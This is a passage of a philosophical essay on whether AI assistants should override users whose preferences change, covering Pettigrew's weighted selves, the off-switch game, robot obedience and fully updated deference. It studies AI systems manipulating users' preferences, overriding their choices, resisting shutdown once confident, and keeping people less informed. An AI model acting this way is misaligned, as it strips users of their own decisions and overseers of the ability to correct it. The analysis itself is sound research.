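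Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, takes a middle course. He had struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt a child, partly because he expected parenthood to change what he valued. Writing about the book later, Pettigrew described treating himself as a collective of selves with different values rather than as one unified person. The collective decides by a weighted average. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, who has applied the idea to AI, sets out the rule for one present self and one future self roughly like this:

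V(A) = Σₛ P(s | A) · [α₀ · U₀(A, s) + α₁ · U₁(A, s)]

Here s is a way things could turn out, P(s | A) is its probability if the person does A, U₀ and U₁ are the values that her present and later selves put on that outcome, and α₀ and α₁ are the weights given to the two selves. Past selves can have weights too. Hare's requirement roughly corresponds to giving equal weight to all the preferences he counts, and the present-aim theory to putting all the weight on U₀.

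### The calculation for Dana

If keeping the money is worth 0, the year of travel is worth +4 by Dana's present preferences and −9 by the preferences she will have at 40. If the AI counts both equally, travel scores 4 − 9 = −5, so the AI blocks the trip for a gain of 5.

Now give her present preferences a weight of 1 and her later ones a weight of w. The AI blocks the trip when

4 − 9w < 0, or equivalently w > 4/9.

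An AI that gave Dana's present preferences twice the weight of her preferences at 40 would therefore still stop her. It could also stop her without being certain that she will change. Suppose that if she doesn't change, she will still rate the trip at +4 when she is 40. With equal weights, the AI blocks the trip whenever the chance that she changes is above 8/13, or about 62%.

Someone might defend giving later selves less weight because they are less like the person now choosing. Parfit thought a person could reasonably care less about a future self with whom she had few psychological connections. If the weight falls by 15% a year, it is just under 4/9 after five years, and the assistant books the flights. If it falls by 14% a year, the assistant blocks them, even though Dana is the same in both cases and somebody else set the rate.

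Giving later preferences less weight the further off they are also makes the assistant's behaviour erratic. Suppose Dana puts off the trip for a year, wants it just as much at 36, and will regret it just as much at 40. The regret is now only four years away, so her later preferences get a weight of 0.52 and the assistant refuses the trip it would have booked a year earlier. Carroll and colleagues consider Pettigrew's proposal a significant step forward, but they similarly object that even reasonable weights could lead to inconsistent plans if someone reassesses them at every decision.

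The figures +4 and −9 also assume that one scale measures both Danas. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to whether we can compare the utilities of different selves. One option, the zero-one rule, gives each self's best outcome a 1 and its worst a 0. With two outcomes, tonight's Dana gives travel 1 and the money 0, the 40-year-old does the reverse, and equal weights produce a tie. The gain of 5 came entirely from the claim that her later regret is more than twice as strong as her present wish, which may be true but can't be inferred from either ranking alone.

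### When the choice decides who she will be

So far, Dana's preferences at 40 have been the same whatever the assistant does. Suppose instead that travel would change her. If she goes, she will care less about security, and at 40 she will rate the trip at +6 relative to keeping the money. If she stays, she will remain a saver, and at 40 she will rate the trip she never took at −9. Either way, she will be glad of what she did. The assistant can no longer take Dana's preferences at 40 as given, because they depend on tonight's decision.

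Averaging alone doesn't determine what Dana should do, because the result depends on which option we set at 0 for every self. If we keep the money at 0, her two selves after going give the trip 4 and 6, an average of 5, while staying averages 0, so she should go. If we instead set the trip at 0 and measure the money against it, going averages 0, while staying gets −4 from tonight's Dana and +9 from the saver, an average of 2.5, so she should stay. Each self compares the trip and the money the same way in both calculations. In the original case the choice of zero made no difference, because the same two selves judged both options. Here the assistant also needs to know how content the traveller would be with her life compared with the saver, and preferences between travel and money don't contain that information.

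Pettigrew describes a case at the opposite extreme. Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise, the book won't meet them, and she will wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't, her standards will stay where they are and she will wish she had written it. An AI that tries to spare her regret will fail whichever option it steers her toward.

Once an AI has a common scale for all possible selves, it also has a reason to favour the ones that are easy to please. Goldstein's example is an AI that may rewrite its own goals and has made 500 paperclips, which it values at 1 each. If it keeps its goal, it will make 500 more, and its present and future selves will both score the result at 1,000. If it switches to valuing staples at 10 each, it will make 500 staples instead. Its present self scores that future at 500, for the paperclips it already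 has, but its future self scores it at 5,000. If both selves count equally, the average is 2,750, so the AI should switch. It makes the same number of objects either way, and switching scores higher mainly because the new self assigns more value to each staple than the old self assigns to each paperclip.

The same arithmetic can apply to a person. In Pettigrew's example, Aneri must choose between training for the police and taking a conservation job. She values conformity only slightly more than self-direction, so police work would frustrate her now. But it would probably make her value conformity more, and it would suit her new values very slightly better than conservation suits her present ones. An AI that considered only how well each job would suit the values she would have while doing it would choose the police for her.

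Pettigrew's remedy is to give more weight to selves whose values are closer to the present self's. A future Aneri with extreme values rates her life highly but gets little weight, so the two effects roughly cancel. This gives tonight's Dana some protection from being replaced by someone more contented, but less from being kept as she is. Pettigrew's Giang values seriousness but wishes he valued it a little less, as his friend Gail does. A rule that favours similar selves gives less weight to the self he is trying to become. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises a related concern about personalised assistants, drawing on the philosopher L. A. Paul. Experiences such as parenthood can transform what people value, and an assistant that anchors people to their present values may prevent experiences that would help them grow.

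### When the AI does the changing

Travel changes Dana's preferences, but an assistant that talks to her every day for five years could change them too. Carroll and colleagues begin with Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. If developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may soothe her worries about her health rather than encourage her to eat well, because soothing her works better. Alice then eats badly, feels fine about it, and is truly satisfied, though this outcome might have horrified her when she made the request.

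To study such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend the standard model of an AI that acts in steps to maximise reward. The standard model uses one fixed function, R(s, a, s′), to score each move from a state s to a state s′ by an action a. Their model uses R_θ(s, a, s′), where θ is the person's "cognitive state", meaning her preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how she judges things. The AI's actions can change θ as well as s, so the designers must choose which θ to use for scoring. If no plan is best under every θ the person could come to have, they call the problem normatively ambiguous.

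Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, whom an AI can expose to conspiracy theories. Before he is exposed, Bob rates each exposure −100 and being left alone +10. The first exposure makes him a believer, and he then rates each further exposure +100. If the AI scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that step, leaving him alone for three steps totals 30, while exposing him each time totals −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Over ten steps, the totals are 100 and 800. Exposing him scores higher in both cases, so the AI converts him. They also prove a more general result for settings with two sets of preferences and a one-way change between them. An AI that scores this way will cause the change if it plans far enough ahead and the person's long-run average reward after the change is higher than any the AI could get without it.

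Making the AI more short-sighted isn't a reliable fix. It may stop the AI from influencing someone over months, but it also makes the AI ignore the delayed harms of its influence. This is how a recommender that optimizes only for the next click ends up serving clickbait.

The paper compares eight objectives. The table gives the results for Bob (over more than two steps) and for Derek, whose case is adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI could spur him to become one, but he would then hate the life.

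| Whose preferences score the outcome | What the AI does to Bob | What the AI does to Derek |
|---|---|---|
| Those he has at each moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Those he has at the end | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry until the last step |
| Those he has at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Those he would have had without the AI | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
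| Those he has at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Those he has now, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| One set that the designers pick | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| Every set he could come to have, each with a veto | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Serving the preferences someone starts with protects Bob, but if he is already a believer when the AI starts learning, the same objective leads the AI to keep him one, and even to re-convert him if he drifts away. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Derek's case is the opposite failure, in which serving his initial ambition turns him into someone who is miserable because of it.

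Two of the objectives leave both men alone, and they do it by permitting the AI very little. The veto rule, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, lets the AI follow a plan π only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every θ the person could reach,

where EU_θ is the expected total reward as judged by θ. Among the plans that pass, the AI picks one that it can't improve for any self without making it worse for another. In many settings the only plan that passes is to do nothing. For Dana in the original case, the rule depends on what "nothing" means. If she would otherwise book the flights herself, cancelling them costs tonight's Dana 4, so the AI may not cancel. If she can't travel without the assistant's help, booking costs the 40-year-old 9, so the AI may not book. Each self can stop the AI from acting on the other's behalf, and whichever Dana prefers the default gets her way.

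An example from Carroll and colleagues suggests that a better formula may not be the answer. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which she doesn't want, or leave her alone. Once she is energised, she wants the nudges, even for times when she is tired. The states, actions and rewards are identical to those in Bob's case. Many people who think the AI should leave Bob alone will think it should nudge Diana, although some will say it should respect her wish to stay on the couch. No rule based only on the preferences and how they change can give opposite verdicts on the two cases. The designers could add whatever distinguishes the cases, but they would have to know what it is, and Carroll and colleagues expect it to be very hard to elicit for every kind of influence an AI might have.

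Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off. They can build a conservative AI that acts only when it would clearly add value, which risks favouring inaction, or they can make hard judgements about which influence is acceptable and risk getting them wrong. The evidence consists of small constructed examples, which prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often it would fail with real people. The model also assumes that the AI already knows every set of preferences a person could have and how each leads to the others. Carroll and colleagues argue that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, because the difficulty remains even with perfect knowledge.

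Later work has mostly tried to make one side of the trade-off more workable. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes capping influence instead of forbidding it. If dₜ measures how far the system has shifted someone's preferences at step t, then the sum of all dₜ must stay below a budget B, and no single dₜ may exceed δ_max. People could still change, but the system could not change them too far or too fast. A cap would slow Bob's conversion, but it would slow Diana's trainer by the same amount. Somebody still has to choose the baseline for measuring the shift, and according to the paper, that baseline depends on culture and on a person's stage of development.

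*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asks which changes should count when people's moral preferences shift between rounds of feedback. The AI should follow later answers if they reflect better-formed preferences, but arguably not if people have stopped considering all the information in front of them. This is sensible, but it again requires sorting sound preferences from unsound ones, this time by what caused them to change.

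An AI can also fail by not noticing that a user's preferences have changed. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests whether assistants keep track of preferences that change over months of conversation. Real conversations don't reveal when or why a preference changed, so the benchmark generates simulated users whose life events alter several related preferences at once. This distinguishes an assistant that forgot what a user said from one that remembers it but hasn't realised that her preferences have changed. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* points out that a system which learns only from historical preferences gives no weight to people's future selves. In its model, stronger anchoring to the past lowers the population's overall utility, and faster updating may offset part of the loss. But an assistant that updates quickly will also adopt Bob's new beliefs as soon as he has them, so whether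 updating is good depends on what changed the user.

### Would she consent afterwards?

The assistant might defend itself by saying that Dana will thank it. Rosemary Carter argued in "Justifying Paternalism" (1977) that a person's consent can justify a paternalistic act, even if it comes only afterwards. This explains many ordinary cases. If someone drags a man back from an unsafe bridge, he usually agrees that this was right once he hears about the bridge. Carter's argument also relies on the person's own judgment instead of an outsider's view of what is good for her.

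An AI that overrides a present choice always acts before the person has consented, so it relies on a prediction that they will. It can then help make that prediction come true. Dana's assistant could block the trip and then spend five years passing on true news of friends who have bought flats and travellers who came home broke. At 40 she might well consent to having been stopped. Alice's assistant also gets her approval without needing to lie, by gradually removing the part of her that would have objected.

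Defenders of nudges have a similar test, that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off as judged by themselves. Pettigrew's "Nudging for changing selves" discusses a worry that Paul and Sunstein raised about this test. If a nudge leads someone into an experience that changes her values, she may approve of the nudge later only because it changed them. Carroll and colleagues report Pettigrew's stronger condition, that the person should agree both before and after the nudge that it is beneficial. Under this condition, approval that the nudge itself produced isn't enough. Dana's later consent also can't justify overriding her while she still insists on the trip, because she doesn't agree beforehand.

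Later approval can mislead even when nobody has been manipulated. In Pettigrew's example, Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, a risk she can avoid by waiting three months. But if she does conceive now, she will probably love that child so much that she wouldn't swap them for any other, and so will be glad she didn't wait. Her gladness would be sincere, but it seems a poor reason not to wait.

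Carter's defence would be better if it depended on what the person would later say both with the interference and without it. Deborah fails this test, because if she waited she would presumably be just as glad that she had. Dana also fails in the version where travel would change her. The original Dana passes, because she wants the money at 40 whether or not the assistant interferes. The defence works best when later preferences don't depend on the interference, which is least likely when the one interfering is an AI that advises the person daily. Even when Dana passes, the test shows only that the later Dana would side with the assistant. It doesn't answer Parfit's question of why the later Dana should outrank the present one.

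### Earlier choices that bind later ones

A choice-respecting AI can ignore these calculations because nobody has instructed it on behalf of the 40-year-old Dana, which leaves only one choice to respect. But Alice gave an instruction about her later self, so when she asks for a burger, two of her choices conflict. If her present choice always prevails, the assistant orders the burger, and she can never use it to hold herself to an earlier decision. If the earlier choice prevails, the assistant refuses a competent adult's dinner order because of an instruction she gave in January.

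The classic case of binding oneself is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged for release when he heard the Sirens. The case is easy because he knew what the song would do to him and the arrangement lasted only as long as the danger did. It isn't obviously paternalism, since paternalism, as Gerald Dworkin defines it, happens without the person's consent, and Ulysses consented in advance. Some psychiatric patients make similar arrangements, known as Ulysses contracts, asking doctors to treat them in a future episode even if they refuse at the time.

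Other precommitments guard against a change of mind rather than a spell of madness. In Pettigrew's example, Fernando can sign a binding pledge to give 10% of his pension payments to effective charities. He wants to sign it now, but expects that once he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children. In Parfit's starker example, a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals expects to inherit land. He signs a document giving it to the peasants, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks. In middle age he asks her to do so. She may feel that the man who could release her from the promise is gone, but her husband isn't confused, and the land is his.

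An assistant could treat Ulysses and Fernando differently by letting an earlier choice set conditions on when a later one takes effect. Alice might ask for a two-day wait before any change to her food rules. That would stop a craving from changing them, and would only briefly delay her if she really has changed her mind. A wait would help Fernando less, because his later preference will outlast any reasonable delay. To bind him fully, the assistant would have to act on his earlier values, which he no longer shares. It would then be treating the retired Fernando roughly as a preference-satisfying AI treats Dana, except that Fernando set up the arrangement himself.

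Dementia makes the problem harder because waiting doesn't help. People write advance directives to say how doctors should treat them if they lose the ability to decide, but a patient may now seem to want something quite different from what they wanted when they signed. In *Remaining True to Ourselves*, Franklin-Hall (2024) looks at smaller cases because he thinks life-and-death ones distort the question. Mr. Amato lives contentedly in a care home and doesn't mind walking around half-dressed, though he used to think privacy and propriety essential to a dignified life. Ms. Bell, who once cared a lot about keeping her heirlooms in the family, now takes joy in giving them to her neighbours.

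Rebecca Dresser holds that a value can't bear on someone's interests once he can no longer care about it, so Mr. Amato's old sense of propriety no longer counts. Ronald Dworkin (not the Dworkin who defined paternalism) held that a person's present outlook has authority only while he still has a sense of his life as a whole. After that, he thought, we should go by the views the person used to hold. Agnieszka Jaworska's requirement is less demanding. People in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease can often still value things and say why they matter, and she thinks others should treat their changed values as they would anyone else's.

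Franklin-Hall thinks neither the past nor the present outlook needs to have all the authority. For each old value, he asks whether the person can still critically reflect on it. If Ms. Bell understands why she wanted to keep the heirlooms and gives them away anyway, she has changed her mind. If she can no longer grasp why they mattered, she hasn't revised that value, and it remains her last authentic verdict, though her pleasure in giving also counts. This is an account of what is good for her, and he explicitly sets aside her right to run her own life. Still, his test shows what a choice-respecting AI would have to find out before treating a new instruction as cancelling an old one. If Ms. Bell told an assistant to ship the clock to a neighbour, it would need to know whether she remembers why the clock mattered to her, but she tends to answer such questions with a joke and change the subject.

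## Does an AI that is unsure what people want defer to them?

Ms. Bell may no longer be able to tell an assistant why her clock mattered to her, but most people usually know more about what they want than anyone watching them does. Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that even the most ordinary person knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, so outsiders who interfere in her private affairs will probably get it wrong. If so, an AI that cares only about satisfying Dana's preferences still has a reason to go along with her choices, because she is more likely than the AI to know what she prefers.

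This reason depends on who knows more, and would apply even if Dana had no special claim to decide. Russell's design for machines that stay unsure what people want relies on a mathematical version of this reason. He and his colleagues argued that such a machine would let people stop or correct it, because it would learn something it needed to know from their objections.

### The off-switch game

The argument first appeared in a simple model by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*. They were worried that an AI with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In their game, a robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human. U may be positive or negative. The human knows what it is, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options.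 It can act at once, which bypasses the human. It can tell her what it plans to do and wait, and she then either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Or it can switch itself off. The payoffs are:

| Robot's move | If the human would switch it off | If the human would let it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | 0 | U |
| Act | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Both players get the same payoff, so the robot has no interests of its own to protect. Its incentive to ask is the difference between what it expects from asking and the best it can do without asking:

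Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0}

Here π(U) is the probability that the human lets the robot go ahead when the action is worth U to her. A rational human allows the action whenever U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. Theorem 1 in the paper says that with a rational human,

Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0)} ≥ 0,

and that Δ is strictly positive if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the robot would otherwise have acted, asking spares the human the harm in the cases where the action is bad. If it would otherwise have switched itself off, asking gains her the benefit in the cases where the action is good. The robot never loses by asking.

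Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, discusses Russell's example of an assistant, Rob, who is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. If Rob is more confident that Alice would approve and puts the value between −10 and 90, booking without asking is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob still asks, but the advantage of asking falls from 8 to 0.5.

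Corollary 1 shows that if a robot is certain about U, asking is optimal only if the human is rational. If the robot is certain that an action would help her but thinks she might refuse, asking can only lose her the benefit. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this conclusion, and say that a robot that knows exactly what someone wants should take steps to prevent her from choosing badly. They attribute the robot's willingness to defer to its uncertainty about the person's preferences and its assumption that she is good at acting on them. Their example of a case with neither is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows that it should drive there safely and the toddler has no idea how to judge its driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

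### When the human can be wrong

Adults also make mistakes, and these change the result. Before Dana says anything about travelling, her assistant considers moving her $40,000 into an account she can't touch for two years. By her own preferences, this is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, where p is at least 0.5. If the assistant asks her, she misjudges with probability e, and either turns down a good plan or approves a bad one. Then

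value of asking = 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e)

value of acting = 10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1)

The assistant therefore asks only if p is at most 1 − e, which is 0.8 if Dana misjudges one time in five. At p = 0.6, asking is worth 4 and acting is worth 2, so it asks. At p = 0.95, asking is worth 7.5 and acting is worth 9, so it locks up the money without asking.

The assistant has reason to defer only while a refusal could change its mind. If it starts out 60% sure of its plan and Dana says no, its confidence falls to 27% by Bayes' rule, and it drops the plan. If it starts out 95% sure, her refusal lowers its confidence only to 83%. It would still want to go ahead, so it sees no use in her answer. Three refusals would bring its confidence down to 23%, but only if each were a fresh judgement with its own chance of error. If she refuses each time because she dislikes being tied down,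 and the assistant classes that dislike as a mistake, it learns nothing from the second and third refusals.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, generalize this calculation to allow for a person who is better at judging good actions than bad ones. Whether the assistant defers depends on the kind of error she makes. If Dana approves every good plan but also one bad plan in five, asking at p = 0.95 is worth 9.4, which is more than acting without asking. If she rejects every bad plan but also one good plan in five, asking is worth only 7.6, and the assistant acts without asking her. So the assistant has a reason to consult people who agree too easily and to avoid consulting people it thinks say no too often. Wängberg and colleagues treat the game as one with possible conflict for a related reason. A robot whose only goal is a person's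 good still won't let her decide if it thinks she is too irrational to judge what is good for her.

Higher stakes make the assistant more cautious. Suppose wrongly locking up the money would make Dana worse off by 100 instead of 10. At p = 0.95 and e = 0.2, asking is then worth 6.6 and acting 4.5, and the assistant would ask until it was about 97.6% sure. This is reassuring about disasters, but above that threshold the assistant would still act without asking.

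Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled error differently, with a human who mostly goes wrong when little is at stake. They assumed that the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and showed that

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction).

The first term multiplies the robot's uncertainty about U, the action's value to the human, by how strongly her decision responds to U. The second multiplies the strength of the robot's best guess by the chance that she overturns it. If the first term is larger, the robot asks her before acting. If her decisions were as unrelated to U as a lightning strike on the robot's power supply, only the second term would remain, and the robot would gain nothing by waiting for them.

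Designers might try to keep an AI deferential by making it less sure than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this with a simulated designer building a robot for unknown customers. Adding uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to ask, but the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from, and an assistant as capable as Dana's has a great many.

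### Should a robot follow orders?

In the off-switch game the robot proposes and the human reacts, whereas Dana gives the orders. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied that case. In each round, a person orders one of several actions and the robot decides whether to do it. Each action has a list of features, and its value is the sum of those features weighted by how much the person cares about each. She knows the weights and the robot doesn't. A blindly obedient robot does whatever she orders. The alternative is a robot that infers the weights from all her orders so far and then does what scores best on its estimate. Milli and colleagues compare them with two measures:

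obedience = P(the robot does what she ordered)

autonomy advantage = E[value of what the robot does − value of what she ordered]

A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage, meaning its gain over following orders, of 0, so a robot can do better than the person's orders only by sometimes disobeying them. The best robot averages over everything it still thinks she might want, and it never does worse in expectation than a blindly obedient one (Theorem 1). It is blindly obedient if and only if the person is perfectly rational (Theorem 3). By this standard, an AI that respects choices is second-best for anyone who ever makes a mistake. Milli and colleagues also found that the less rational the person is, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, although it learns more slowly because her orders are worse evidence of what she wants.

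They simulated a robot choosing among 10 actions with 10 features each, drawing the features and the weights the person placed on them at random from normal distributions. The person's orders were noisy, with a noise level of 2, where 0 means perfectly rational and very large values mean random. The robot estimated her weights by finding the set that made her orders so far most probable. Over time it earned more reward than an obedient robot would have, and it obeyed less, until it followed her only when her order was the best one available. Her simulated mistakes followed the pattern the robot assumed, which is about as favourable a setting as a disobedient robot could have.

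The results were worse when the robot's model left out something the person cared about. Suppose Dana asks for a hotel because her sister is staying there, although the one next door is cheaper and more comfortable. If her assistant's model includes only price and comfort, no weighting of the two can explain her request, so the assistant treats it as a mistake and books the other hotel. In the simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have and could do worse than robots that simply followed orders. In the paper's words, "The autonomy advantage can easily become the rebellion regret." Robots with irrelevant extra features did much better. They obeyed more than a robot with the right model and still gained the full advantage in the end.

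Milli and colleagues offer a partial remedy. A robot with an adequate model should nearly always agree with a person's first order when it has no other evidence. So they had their robot obey the first ten orders regardless of its own judgment, and checked how often it would have agreed with each one taken alone. If the rate was well below 100%, the robot concluded that its model was missing something and kept obeying. This robot did better than the original when features were missing, and equally well when they weren't. The researchers advise aiming in the long run for robots that decide intelligently when to obey, and in the meantime making sure that robots err on the side of obedience.

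### When the AI knows things the human doesn't

Both papers assume that the human has all the relevant information, though she may make mistakes. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption of full information but keeps the human perfectly rational. It shows that the robot may then have a reason to act without asking her.

In their example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI doesn't. The AI knows whether its code is of the older or the newer type, and she doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

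| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, her best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, where a crash is possible. This gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The AI does better if it runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code, which gives an average of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Always asking does worse, even though her judgement is perfect, because she would sometimes refuse code that the AI knows can do little harm.

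Dana and her assistant often know different things, since she knows what she cares about and it knows the job market. Garber and colleagues prove that one side can make all the decisions without lowering the payoff if it already knows everything the other side knows, or if the other side can share everything it has seen. So if the assistant can fully explain the job market to Dana, it can always defer to her, and if Dana can fully explain what she cares about to the assistant, it never needs to defer. The payoff alone doesn't determine which of them should explain.

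Between these extremes, the effects of information are hard to predict. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, telling the human the exact version instead of just its first digit raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3, but the AI then asks her less often. If she ignores what the AI's decision to ask reveals about its code, extra information can lower the payoff, and the AI could have an incentive to keep her less informed. Garber and colleagues don't claim that such cases are common. They also assume a single round and no penalty for asking. Rob gained only 0.5 from asking a fairly predictable Alice, so he would stop asking if the time she lost reading his message outweighed that gain.

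Neth's objections concern the robot's own reasoning. Theorem 1 resembles I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off in expectation. Good's theorem holds for an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Neth argues that real AIs may not meet either condition. Designers may want an AI that gives extra weight to the worst case, and such an AI can prefer not to learn because the evidence might mislead it. Exact updating is also too hard to compute in general, and an agent that suspects it will update wrongly can have good reason to turn down free information.

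Even an ideal reasoner may mishear. If Rob might hear Alice's yes as a no, or her no as a yes, asking quickly loses value. With Neth's figures, the less confident Rob should still ask unless he mishears her more than about 31% of the time, while the more confident Rob should stop asking once the chance of mishearing passes about 1.2%.

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) had machine learning models learn a simulated person's tastes from her choices, such as how much butter she likes in a risotto. She could choose wrongly when she liked two options almost equally. They found that an AI will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) reaches the same conclusion, assuming utilitarianism, expected utility maximisation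 and Bayesian reasoning.

Existing systems may not work this way. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer architecture behind today's language models obviously corresponds to rules such as maximising expected utility, and such a model has no explicit list of the things Dana might want with a probability for each. Researchers have built other systems that do keep track of a user's possible goals. *The Oversight Game*, a 2025 paper on a related problem, describes one called AssistanceZero, which helps a Minecraft player and can handle over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The paper calls it the first approach of this kind to scale.

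### What happens once the AI has learned enough?

An AI that defers in order to learn has less reason to defer as it learns. In the savings example, the assistant is at first 60% sure that Dana would want her money locked up, so it asks. She says yes, which makes it 86% sure. When the same question comes up a year later, the assistant doesn't ask, because 86% is above the 80% limit.

Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call the general version of this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains it with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour but doesn't know which colour that is. Humans try to shut it down, and argue that it should let them because they know the colour and it doesn't. The AI asks them what the colour is, they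 say red, and it goes off to make red paperclips. Its only reason to listen to them was their knowledge, which it could get without giving up control.

Yudkowsky argues that the AI will gather evidence about what people want for as long as doing so is worth the effort. It will then average over any uncertainty that remains and behave just like an AI with a fixed goal, which has no reason to let anyone stop it. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist being switched off now, so that it can act on what it learns.

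Russell replied that the AI would begin with a wide range of hypotheses about what people want and narrow them down gradually, acting cautiously and asking permission while it could still learn. Staying on to observe people is itself an action, so by the reasoning of the off-switch game, the AI should ask if it isn't sure they would allow it. He thought the AI could become certain that people want something as absurd as paperclips only if its designers had excluded their true preferences from its initial hypotheses. A small error needn't matter much. If the AI's final goal still gave people 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably be far better off than through their own efforts.

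Yudkowsky answered that the AI will stop asking once it expects further evidence not to be worth the effort, even if it is still uncertain. He also expects any learning rule that people can currently write down to settle on something far from what they value. A perfect rule would produce an AI that did what people want, but they still couldn't switch it off. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) supports treating doing people good and accepting correction as separate properties, by proving that an AI can have either one without the other.

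According to the Astral Codex Ten post, the two men disagree mainly about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. That matters a great deal for safety but less for Dana's trip, where the trouble arises even if Russell is right. If the assistant learns everything about her correctly and finds that her preferences favour three months abroad, then her request for a year is a mistake that it already understands, and it books the three months. By the standard in Theorem 1 of Milli and colleagues, the best robot should do exactly that.

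A milder problem arises when Dana isn't mistaken. Russell says that an AI that is certain what the human will decide is indifferent between asking and going ahead. So an assistant that knew Dana would say yes could spend her savings on flights before she had mentioned a trip, and do no worse by its own measure. Many people would still want to be asked.

### Error and abuse as reasons for a rule

Instead of relying on the assistant's doubts, designers could give it a standing rule to follow Dana's decisions about her own affairs, however sure it is that she is wrong. Mill argued for roughly this kind of rule for how society should treat people's private choices in general. He thought that a society that interfered whenever it felt confident would mostly do harm.

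The strength of this argument depends on how well the assistant's confidence matches its accuracy. In the savings example, an assistant that reports 95% confidence should bypass Dana only if it is right more than 80% of the time when it reports that figure. If it is right 95% of the time, the rule leaves her 1.5 points worse off per decision. If it is right only half the time, the rule leaves her 3 points better off. Milli and colleagues show how such overconfidence can arise. The assistant that didn't know about Dana's sister had no way to represent what it was missing, so it couldn't have lowered its confidence to allow for it. Developers also give the same assistant to many people, so one with no notion of family loyalty will misread everyone who acts out of family loyalty, while a relative who misreads Dana affects only her.

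Correcting the assistant's confidence would be better still, and Milli and colleagues' ten-order test is an attempt to do that. But the test detects only the gaps that show up in early orders. A rule also protects Dana from gaps that nobody has noticed, but it loses the benefit of the cases where the assistant was right.

The risk of abuse is a separate reason for the rule, and it would apply even to a very accurate assistant. If an assistant may override Dana whenever it judges her to be mistaken, then anyone who can influence that judgement can override her too. A bank that supplied the assistant could set e slightly too high, so that the assistant moved customers' money into locked accounts, supposedly for their own good. Outsiders would struggle to prove wrongdoing, because they would have to show that the assistant's estimate of Dana's preferences was dishonest, which is much harder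 than checking whether it followed her instructions.

The rule can be abused too. If a swindler talks Dana into transferring her savings, an assistant that never second-guesses her will make the transfer. A strict rule would also have the car obey the toddler, so designers would need exceptions, and someone would have to judge when they apply. These problems favour a rule with narrow, stated exceptions that the assistant can't widen merely because it is confident. I still expect such a rule to do better than case-by-case judgement at present, mainly because nobody has shown that an assistant's confidence about what a person really wants is reliable enough to justify overriding what she says.

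That is a judgement about present conditions. Milli and colleagues recommended erring towards obedience "in the meantime", and both arguments for the rule weaken as assistants become more accurate and easier to audit. If independent checks showed that Dana's assistant was right about her 99% of the time, and she was right 80% of the time, following the rule would leave her 1.9 points worse off per decision by her own preferences. An AI built to satisfy those preferences would then have good reason to drop the rule. Anyone who thinks the assistant should still book the year abroad must believe that it owes Dana deference however well it knows what she wants.

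## Can respect for choice be built in as one more thing to maximise?

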